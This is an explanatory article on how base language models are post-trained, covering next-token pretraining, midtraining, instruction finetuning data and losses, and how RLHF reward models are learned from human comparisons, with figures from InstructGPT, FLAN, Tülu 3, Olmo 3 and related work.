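# Instruction finetuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback on top of pretrained base models

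## Base models and the training that follows them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Companies turn such a network into an assistant like ChatGPT in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns from a very large body of text to predict how documents continue. The result is a base model. During post-training, developers train the base model further, on examples of good answers and on judgements of its own answers, until it responds to requests as an assistant would. The oldest post-training methods are instruction finetuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

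Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a paper on tracing a model's output to its training documents, reports that OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had 4,575 billion tokens (chunks of text) of pretraining data and 1.6 billion tokens of post-training data. That is about one post-training token for every 2,900 in pretraining. The ratio understates the work involved, because in reinforcement learning the model writes much of its own training text. Still, most of what users recognise as the assistant's manner emerges during post-training, and much of the research is about how such a small addition can have this effect and how much of the result was already in the base model.

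### Predicting the next token

A token is often a whole word, sometimes part of one or a single character. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, explains that the byte-pair encoding algorithm chooses tokens by how often they occur, and that the resulting vocabulary usually holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. The network receives only the tokens' ID numbers. Until recently, this made models bad at counting the r's in "strawberry", because they receive the word as a few tokens instead of ten letters.

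Training works by guess and correction. The model takes in a stretch of a document and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss, the number that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows:

loss = −log p(next token | all tokens before it)

The loss is 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it 1 percent. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make that token slightly more probable in the same context, and repeats this across the corpus. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that training usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. To produce text, software draws a token from the model's predicted probabilities, appends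 it to the document and runs the model again.

Nothing in this loss mentions truth, usefulness or a reader with a question. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus: if 30 percent of documents with a given opening go one way and 70 percent another, the best prediction is 30 and 70. The outcome is a distribution over continuations of documents. For dialogue, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the distribution that the model approximates as a mixture over possible speakers. With c for the conversation so far, u for the next utterance and z for the hidden state of whoever is talking (their beliefs, goals, mood):

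p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Sampling from a base model can be thought of as picking a speaker who fits the context, then picking something that speaker would say. A short context fits many speakers, so ten samples may come from ten different sorts of person. A base model would match human writing exactly only if its data were representative and its training perfect, but real base models come fairly close on one test. Kang and colleagues found that base models assigned roughly as much probability to what people actually wrote next in a conversation as to their own samples. The instruction-finetuned versions of the same models assigned far higher probability to their own output than to the human text.

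A base model has no fixed speaker. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether models take on traits from characters in stories. DeepSeek-V3.1 Base had no default assistant to question, so each test began with a few lines of sample dialogue that set one up.

### One prompt, two continuations

Lambert illustrates the contrast with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush as governor of Florida and John McCain as a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by post-training that model, writes a full sentence naming Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both outputs contain the fact, but the base model continues the text as something like a list of officeholders, while the assistant responds as if the prompt were a question.

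As Šekrst (2026) points out in *Who Put the I in AI?*, a base model may respond to a question with another question, because questions in ordinary documents often come one after another. For example, "What is the capital of France?" could be the first line of a quiz, and the next line might well ask about Germany.

Even without further training, a base model can be led to answer questions if the prompt is a document whose natural continuation is an answer. The prompt can begin with a few solved questions, which is called few-shot prompting, or use a template, which is fixed text that announces a conversation between a user and an assistant. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics problems and had another model judge whether each response answered the problem or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek base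 models answered more often with a suitable template. With eight attempts per problem, every model tested solved some of the problems. Prompting may be able to achieve much more than this. Kang and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues in which base models, shown a few examples of the right style, matched instruction-finetuned models on a broad evaluation.

A base model's results can change sharply with the prompt, though. In the same mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, averaged 38.2 percent across five benchmarks when given only the question, 23.8 percent when four solved examples came first, and 0.0 percent with the template that DeepSeek had used for its own model. Post-training spares users the search for the right wording, but some dependence on format remains. When Šekrst removed the chat template (the markers that show whose turn it is to speak) from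 post-trained versions of a small OLMo 2 model, the share of responses in which the model referred to itself as an AI fell from 31–34 percent to 5–7 percent.

### What the later stages do

Instruction finetuning, often called supervised finetuning (SFT), continues next-token training on requests paired with good answers. It uses the loss given above, applied to the answer tokens. After this training, the model writes a reply by default.

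In RLHF, people pick the better of two answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness.

For tasks whose results can be checked, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with that check. A math problem's final answer can be compared with the correct one, and code can be run against tests. The model attempts a task, the check determines the reward, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

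Some vocabulary comes along with reinforcement learning. The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to each request. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually from just before reinforcement learning begins. In RLHF, developers keep the policy close to the reference so that it does not drift into strange text that happens to score well, and they measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

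KL(policy ‖ reference) = the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of log policy(answer) − log reference(answer)

The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. It is an average over answers sampled from the policy, and each answer that the policy makes ten times as probable as the reference does adds log 10, about 2.3, to the sum being averaged. The divergence is therefore large when the policy often writes answers that the reference would almost never write. People loosely call it a distance, although its value changes if the two models swap places.

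### From Atari to ChatGPT

Learning from human preferences began with agents that play games and control simulated bodies. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of agents, many of which were playing Atari games, and trained the agents on a reward learned from those choices. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, GPT-2, in 2019. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models to write summaries that people preferred.

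Instruction finetuning developed separately from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2021, Wei and colleagues at Google rewrote a large collection of existing language tasks as instructions and finetuned a model on them. The dataset, FLAN, is still in use. OpenAI combined the two methods in early 2022 with InstructGPT, which was trained first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning against a reward model. ChatGPT followed that November.

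The practice of post-training is older than the term. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the term to OpenAI and dates its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in 2023. By then, "RLHF" had become a poor name for the whole process. It fit even less well after Tülu 3 named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 made that method famous in early 2025.

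### The blurred edge of "base"

The description so far, in which pretraining uses raw documents and everything assistant-like is added afterwards, was roughly accurate in 2020. It is less accurate for most base models that developers release today, for two reasons, one deliberate and the other mostly unintentional.

Developers deliberately add instruction data before post-training, in a phase called midtraining. The term has no standard definition, as Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. Their working definition is a phase between pretraining and post-training, shorter than the former and typically longer than the latter, that mixes specialised data such as code, mathematics and instructions into the general text. The training task is still next-token prediction, and developers commonly publish the result as the "base" model.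 According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the Yi-Lightning model got its first instruction data in a phase that took up the last 12.5 percent of its pretraining tokens. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites studies in which instruction data making up about 1 percent of the samples significantly reduced the instruction finetuning needed later.

Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's successor to OLMo 2, is the best-documented case. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) included instruction data and thinking traces (step-by-step reasoning, much of it written by other models) in a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for post-training. When they compared midtraining mixes of the same total length with and without this material, including it raised the model's average score on their tests for base models from 48.8 to 50.7, and its mathematics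 score from 43.1 to 48.7. The comparison removed instructions and thinking traces together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Experiments by Liu and colleagues on much smaller models, of up to a billion parameters, give some reason to attribute the gains to the traces. In those experiments, midtraining on FLAN instructions barely changed the loss after finetuning, while midtraining on code cut the loss on a Python dataset from 2.17 to 1.89.

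Developers differ on whether to introduce chat tokens before finetuning. Ettinger and colleagues tried including the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, and the base model began to emit them unprompted. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 49 to 0, mostly because the stray tokens broke the software that extracts the answer. They used plain line breaks between messages instead. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding chat and tool-use tokens at midtraining, with a special warm-up to keep the larger model's training stable.

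The less deliberate reason is that the web now contains text written by AI assistants. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by some 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. Some of that text is assistants' replies, so a model trained to predict it learns to predict how assistants respond.

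Recent base models differ in how much they behave like assistants. In the mathematics tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 base models answered every question without a template. The researchers suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions and answers joined together, which would make them "SFT-like". This is a hypothesis, though the developers of Qwen2.5-Math did use question-and-answer data from chat models in pretraining. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without a template, and the researchers call it a nearly pure base model.

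There is much less evidence that base models speak as an AI than that they answer questions. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in the training data of two families of small models. It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a corpus from 2020. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later corpus that includes assistant transcripts, and about 2,664 times per billion in the instruction data for OLMo 2. Šekrst had predicted that the OLMo 2 base model, which was trained on the newer kind of text, would increasingly describe itself as an AI as pretraining went on, but it did not. When asked about its own mind in various ways, the base model wrote about AIs in the third person in 29 percent of its continuations. It seldom wrote as an AI, and 74 percent of the cases where it did came from prompts asking it to continue a story about a chatbot. These models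 have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and their data predates much of the recent growth in generated text, so the result may not carry over to the large base models of 2026.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a consistent result in larger models. Its experiments pushed two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along the direction that corresponds to the assistant persona in the internal activity of their post-trained versions. The base models tended to write as helpful human characters, so the association with being an AI seems to form during post-training.

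A few developers now offer models closer to the older kind of base model. The American company Arcee released a checkpoint named TrueBase alongside its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, taken after the model had trained on 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data. Arcee remarks in its announcement, *Trinity Large*, that most "base" releases include some instruction data. Even TrueBase was probably trained partly on model-written text. Arcee's supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the full run of 17 trillion, and if all of it was used, at least a trillion must have come before the checkpoint, since only 7 trillion tokens came after it. Microsoft AI (2026) went further with MAI-Thinking-1, using no model-written data in pretraining and trying to filter AI-generated pages out of what it collected. For most other models, when researchers find that "the base model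 could already do this", the ability may come partly from midtraining.

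## How instruction finetuning works

Instruction finetuning makes a base model answer a request instead of extending it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, quote a failure from early work with GPT models. Given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog", the model continued with "The small dog crossed the road." Finetuning has to make a French translation more probable than a continuation like this one.

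### From a request and an answer to a weight update

Developers first collect requests and, for each one, an answer they want the model to give. They then use a chat template to join each pair into a single text. As RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains, special tokens in the template mark where each message begins and ends and which role it belongs to. Requests go in the user's messages and answers in the assistant's. A system message may come first to give background, such as the date, or instructions, such as to talk like a pirate. When someone uses the model, software puts the conversation into the same template and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the text from there.

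The exact choice of markers seems to matter little. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared five templates on an intermediate version of its data. Four of the resulting models had average scores within 0.4 points of each other, and the fifth scored a point lower.

Training uses the next-token loss from pretraining but counts only the tokens of the answer:

loss = −(1/N) Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the t-th token of the joined text, mₜ is 1 if that token belongs to the answer and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of answer tokens. Setting mₜ to 0 for the request is called masking, and it means that training doesn't push the model to write requests of its own. The request still affects training, because the probability of every answer token depends on the tokens before it.

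In this example, the model learns to answer the earlier translation request with "Le petit chien". The probabilities below are invented, and each French word counts as one token.

| Part of the text | mₜ | Probability from the model | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | 0 | not counted | |
| Translate to French: The small dog | 0 | not counted | |
| Marker that closes the user's turn | 0 | not counted | |
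| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | 0 | not counted | |
| Le | 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| petit | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chien | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Marker that closes the assistant's turn | 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The four counted terms add up to 5.52, so the loss is 1.38. The optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights so that these four tokens become more probable after this request.

The largest term in the example comes from the closing marker, and learning to stop is part of finetuning. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3 before finetuning usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. In a small demonstration in the RLHF Book, a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model at first rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred updates, it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should.

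Developers differ in how they compute the loss. In a conversation with several turns, some count every assistant message, while others count only the last. They also differ in how they average over answers of different lengths. If a batch holds one answer of 10 tokens and another of 1,000, averaging within each answer and then over the two gives each token of the short answer 100 times the weight of a token in the long one. Averaging over all tokens at once weights them equally. *Tulu 3* reports an accidental mix of the two methods. A widely used software library switched between them depending on how it split up a batch, and models trained with it came out worse than those trained with other software. *Tulu 3* therefore sums the loss over all tokens, which also weights them equally.

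Finetuning also moves the weights in smaller steps than pretraining. The learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, peaked at 0.0003 in OLMo 2's pretraining and 0.00001 in its finetuning, according to the RLHF Book. Finetuning runs are short, too. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model took two passes through the data and six hours on 32 GPUs.

### Existing tasks rewritten as instructions

The procedure needs answers, and the easiest early source was the datasets that language researchers had already built. For example, a template can turn a dataset of film reviews labeled positive or negative into instruction data by adding a question about the reviewer's opinion and using the label as the answer.

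Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, made FLAN by finetuning a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on 62 datasets phrased as instructions. They wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review with a given opinion. Finetuning used about 250 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion used in pretraining.

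The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general or only the tasks it had practised. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and held out one cluster at a time. To test natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), they trained a model only on other clusters. Holding out a single dataset would have been a much weaker test. Jurafsky and Martin point out that one large instruction collection contains 25 datasets for this task. A model tested on one of them could have practised on the other 24.

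On the held-out tasks, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had solved examples in its prompt. On 10 datasets, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had examples. These counts use the template that did best on separate development data. Wei and colleagues also finetuned models on the same tasks without instructions, using either bare inputs and outputs or just the name of the dataset. These models did substantially worse on held-out tasks, so training on many tasks does not by itself explain the gain. Training on more clusters generally helped, but only the larger models benefited from instruction finetuning.

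FLAN gained little on tasks that already resembled pretraining. It beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which ask the model to finish a sentence or paragraph. Instructions add almost nothing to such tasks and can even lower scores. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the finetuned model T0 scored 34 percent on HellaSwag, a test of this kind, with instructions in the prompt and 58 percent without them.

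T0 was a parallel project with a similar method. Its 36 contributors wrote prompts in whatever style they liked, and the researchers held out four types of task at once. With 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. When Sanh and colleagues increased the number of prompts per training dataset from one to an average of 5.7, the typical score rose on 8 of the 11 datasets, and scores became less sensitive to the wording of the question on 7. Wei and colleagues had seen almost no effect from adding templates. Sanh and colleagues suspect the results differed because their prompts were more varied, but they did not test this.

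### Answers written by hired people

FLAN and T0 were evaluated on academic tasks, which differed from the requests OpenAI's customers made. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test to write answers to prompts, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. Many came from customers who had typed them into a web interface for earlier versions of the model, and the contractors wrote the rest. For the first version, the contractors wrote all the prompts because people seldom sent instructions to the plain GPT-3.

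The researchers compared this data with the academic collections by finetuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, from T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN version 78 percent of the time and to those of the T0 version 79 percent. InstructGPT had also gone through RLHF, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the contractors' answers. In a better comparison, against a GPT-3 finetuned on those answers alone, the FLAN version won 30 percent of the time and the T0 version 27 percent. Ouyang and colleagues call this "slightly worse", but labelers chose the model trained on some 13,000 prompts about seven times in ten, over models trained on roughly 75 times as many examples.

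They give two reasons. The first is that academic datasets concentrate on tasks that software can score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. The second is that academic datasets tend to be less varied than real users' requests. The test did favour the contractors' data, because the test prompts came from the same interface as the training prompts, though from different customers. The ranking might well be different on academic tasks. The results are consistent with the RLHF Book's advice that the best prompts for finetuning resemble those the model will receive in use.

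### Answers written by models

Hiring people to write answers is expensive, and Wang and colleagues argue that people asked to invent tasks mostly come up with familiar ones. They had GPT-3 write its own training data instead. The researchers and their labmates first wrote 175 tasks. Each prompt then showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and GPT-3 generated new ones. It then wrote an input and an answer for each. For classification tasks, it wrote the label before the input, because inputs written first tended to fit the same label. When it wrote inputs first for grammar checking, for instance, they were usually grammatical sentences. A filter discarded instructions whose wording was too close to existing ones.

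This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that only 54 percent were valid in every part. Even so, finetuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on 119 unseen types of task from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model, finetuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 had written all of the data except the 175 starting tasks, so finetuning probably taught it how to respond more than it taught it new facts. Some of the 33-point gain may come from the model learning to end its answers sooner, since a rambling answer overlaps poorly with a short reference.

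In 2023, the developers of the model Alpaca kept this way of generating requests but took the answers from text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). Training on another model's output, a form of distillation, is now common. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, human-written datasets of around 10,000 examples were the state of the art. Large model-written datasets now work best on most tasks, according to the RLHF Book.

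The developers of Tülu 3, for example, built such a dataset from 939,344 prompts. If a person or a leading model had already answered a prompt, they generally kept the answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the missing answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to new Python problems. Models tend to repeat themselves when asked for thousands of problems. To get more variety, the developers included one of about 250,000 short descriptions of people in each request, such as "a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks", and asked for a problem from that person's point of view.

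For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues assembled over two million examples. Two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers, including the reasoning before them. One advantage of models is that they can attempt a problem repeatedly. For one set of coding problems, QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and the researchers used tests to filter out incorrect ones. But a model trained on another model's answers can also learn unwanted traits from them. The researchers therefore filtered out answers that mentioned other AI developers, and reasoning with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values. Less visible traits can also pass between the models.

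### How much data, and of what kind

For a narrow change in behaviour, a few hundred examples may be enough. Jurafsky and Martin cite work by Bianchi and colleagues in which 500 safety examples, mixed into a large instruction dataset, substantially reduced harmful answers. Small datasets can also work well for ordinary chat without mathematics or code. LIMA, a 2023 chat model, was finetuned on only 1,000 examples. A model meant for many tasks needs more. The RLHF Book suggests that around a million prompts can be enough for excellent results after the later stages of post-training, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that.

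The Tülu 3 experiments give some idea of what the extra data does. When the researchers trained on larger and larger portions of their dataset, the average score kept rising up to the full set. The GSM8K score rose a lot, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell. They also removed one kind of data at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's training:

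| Data removed | Test most relevant to it | Score with the data | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 76.2 | 64.1 |
| Problems written with personas | IFEval (exact instructions, such as a set number of paragraphs) | 72.8 | 53.6 |
| Safety | Average of six safety tests | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| Real user conversations | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat) | 12.4 | 7.5 |

In each case, the average score across all tests fell by only one or two points. Each kind of data mostly improved the skill it covered, which suggests that a larger dataset helps largely by covering more skills.

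Improving one skill can also weaken another. In experiments for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. Adding persona-based examples of exact instructions nearly doubled the score on IFEval, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Every dataset they tried helped on at least one test, so they included some of each.

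### What imitation leaves out

The loss depends only on how much probability the model gives to one particular answer, regardless of how good the alternatives are. In the translation example, the model gave "Le" a probability of 0.20, for a loss of 1.61. That loss would be the same however the other 0.80 was distributed. Some of it might have gone to "In", as the start of "In French, that is *le petit chien*", and some to "The", as the start of "The small dog crossed the road". The update lowers the model's score for each alternative in proportion to its probability, so it can penalize a good answer as much as a useless one, because nothing in the data indicates which is worse.

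The loss also treats every answer token as equally important. One wrong digit can ruin a 500-token solution, even though it affects only one of the 500 terms in the loss. This may partly explain why the loss is an unreliable guide to quality. When Ouyang and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on the contractors' answers, the loss on held-out answers began to rise after one pass through the data. But people's ratings of the model's answers kept improving with more passes, and they trained for 16.

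Another problem is that the model learns from text it did not write. During finetuning, it predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, but in use it has to continue from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A mistake early in a solution can put the model in a situation the examples never covered and lead to more mistakes. The examples may also state facts that the base model never learned, and training it to assert them may encourage it to make things up.

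Finetuning on more good answers can eventually make a model worse. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that had already gone through instruction finetuning and averaged 70.3 on ten tests. They finetuned it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, which averages 83.2 on the same tests. The model's average dropped to 64.5, and all ten scores fell. The researchers suspect that these answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. They then paired each of the same Qwen3 32B answers with a much worse one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the original model to prefer the better answer. Its average rose to 72.9, with gains on seven of the ten tests.

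## How a reward model is learned from human comparisons

Unlike example answers, the comparisons used in RLHF include a worse answer that training can move the model away from. They also train the reward model to score answers that nobody has read.

### Why people compare answers

Telling a good answer from a bad one is usually easier than writing a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the backflip. Such agents practise for hundreds or thousands of hours, far too long for people to judge everything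 they do, so a reward learned from the contractors' choices had to replace human judgement most of the time.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some tasks, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Scores also vary between people, so one person's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8. Many labeling interfaces do ask how much better one answer is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. But Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) that developers usually keep only which answer won. If both answers are wrong, the winner may just be the one that is less wrong.

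### From choices to scores

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

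loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 73 percent. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chooses A and 1.31 if the labeler chooses B. Either way, training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the other. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so surprising labels change the model most. Here it is 0.27 if the labeler chose A and 0.73 if the labeler chose B.

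Some surprising labels are mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people choose at random 10 percent of the time. The predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring option then never rises above 95 percent, however far apart the scores are, so one careless label can't produce an enormous loss.

Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A gap reflects how predictably people choose one response over another, which is only loosely related to how strongly they prefer it. If 73 of 100 labelers choose response A over response B, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether they consider A slightly better or vastly better.

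The formula also puts all answers on one scale, so if A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, A must beat C 88 percent of the time. Real preferences can break this rule. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course notes that when the choices are complex, people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It adds that preferences also depend on framing and change while people are labeling.

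### A language model with a new output layer

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Developers replace the layer that produces token probabilities with a small one that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single numerical score. This new layer typically starts random, but the rest of the network keeps what it learned in pretraining and, usually, in instruction finetuning, so tens of thousands of comparisons can be enough. For example, the network can already represent whether a summary contradicts its source, and training on the comparisons mainly has to adjust how much that affects the score.

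Pretraining leaves a reward model with some leanings that nobody chose. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying pretrained models' probabilities for these words differed in the same way.

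Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data would remove the difference by training their own Llama and Gemma reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only early in training. It took roughly 100,000 or more to largely remove it, and even 100,000 did not close the gap between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Most of this evidence comes from one-word answers, so the effect on the scores of ordinary, longer answers is less certain.

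### Learning to summarise Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported the method's first convincing success with language. The researchers, at OpenAI, finetuned models on Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had written themselves, then had the models write new summaries. Hired labelers compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

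Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to the Reddit authors' own 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the authors' summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries, which tend to cover more of the post. With length taken into account, labelers still preferred its summaries to the authors' about 65 percent of the time.

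The reward model was also worse than people at recognizing when a shorter summary was better. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time. The model was more sensitive to meaning, scoring an original summary above a version with the participants' roles swapped in 97.2 percent of cases. On news articles, which it had never trained on, its scores matched labelers' choices 66.5 percent of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other.

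Stiennon and colleagues also trained reward models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. Collecting the feedback took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the researchers could not afford to test whether spending the same effort on writing good summaries would have worked as well.

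### InstructGPT's comparisons

Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to the full range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. The contractors who wrote the example answers also ranked models' answers to some 33,000 prompts. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Each contractor saw between four and nine answers at once, which gave 6 pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. Each answer appeared in several pairs, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, because training a larger one could be unstable.

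Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 ± 3 percent of the time, or 71 ± 4 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. These results combine the effects of instruction finetuning and reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 that had only gone through instruction finetuning about 73 percent of the time, and this figure better measures what training on human comparisons added.

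Most of the judges had also made the choices that trained the reward model, but a separate group of labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 gave similar results. The judges preferred the small model's responses to customers' requests over the large one's, but this doesn't mean that the small model knew more.

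The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons, which limits how accurate a reward model can be. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual labeler's choice between 73 percent of the time, if all the disagreement came from pairs that are toss-ups, and 84 percent, if it were spread evenly over all pairs. In a test of generalisation, the reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy and those of other labelers with 69.6 percent, so they may already have been close to the limit.

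### Whose preferences, and what one score loses

A reward model learns the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's labelers as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers also shaped the labels through their instructions, which for the training data put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. Most of the prompts came from customers, who were not a random sample either, since the waiting list for access had started with OpenAI employees. To save money, the researchers had only one person label each comparison in most cases, so the data rarely showed where people disagreed.

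Datasets with several labels per comparison show how common disagreement can be. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two screened experts each labeled on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of them, though some of these disagreements may be about how much better one answer was rather than which was better. The crowdworkers' labels still ranked the dataset's six models in the same order as the experts' labels did. Averaging over thousands of comparisons hides disagreement when the goal is only to rank a few models, but a reward model has to learn from the individual comparisons.

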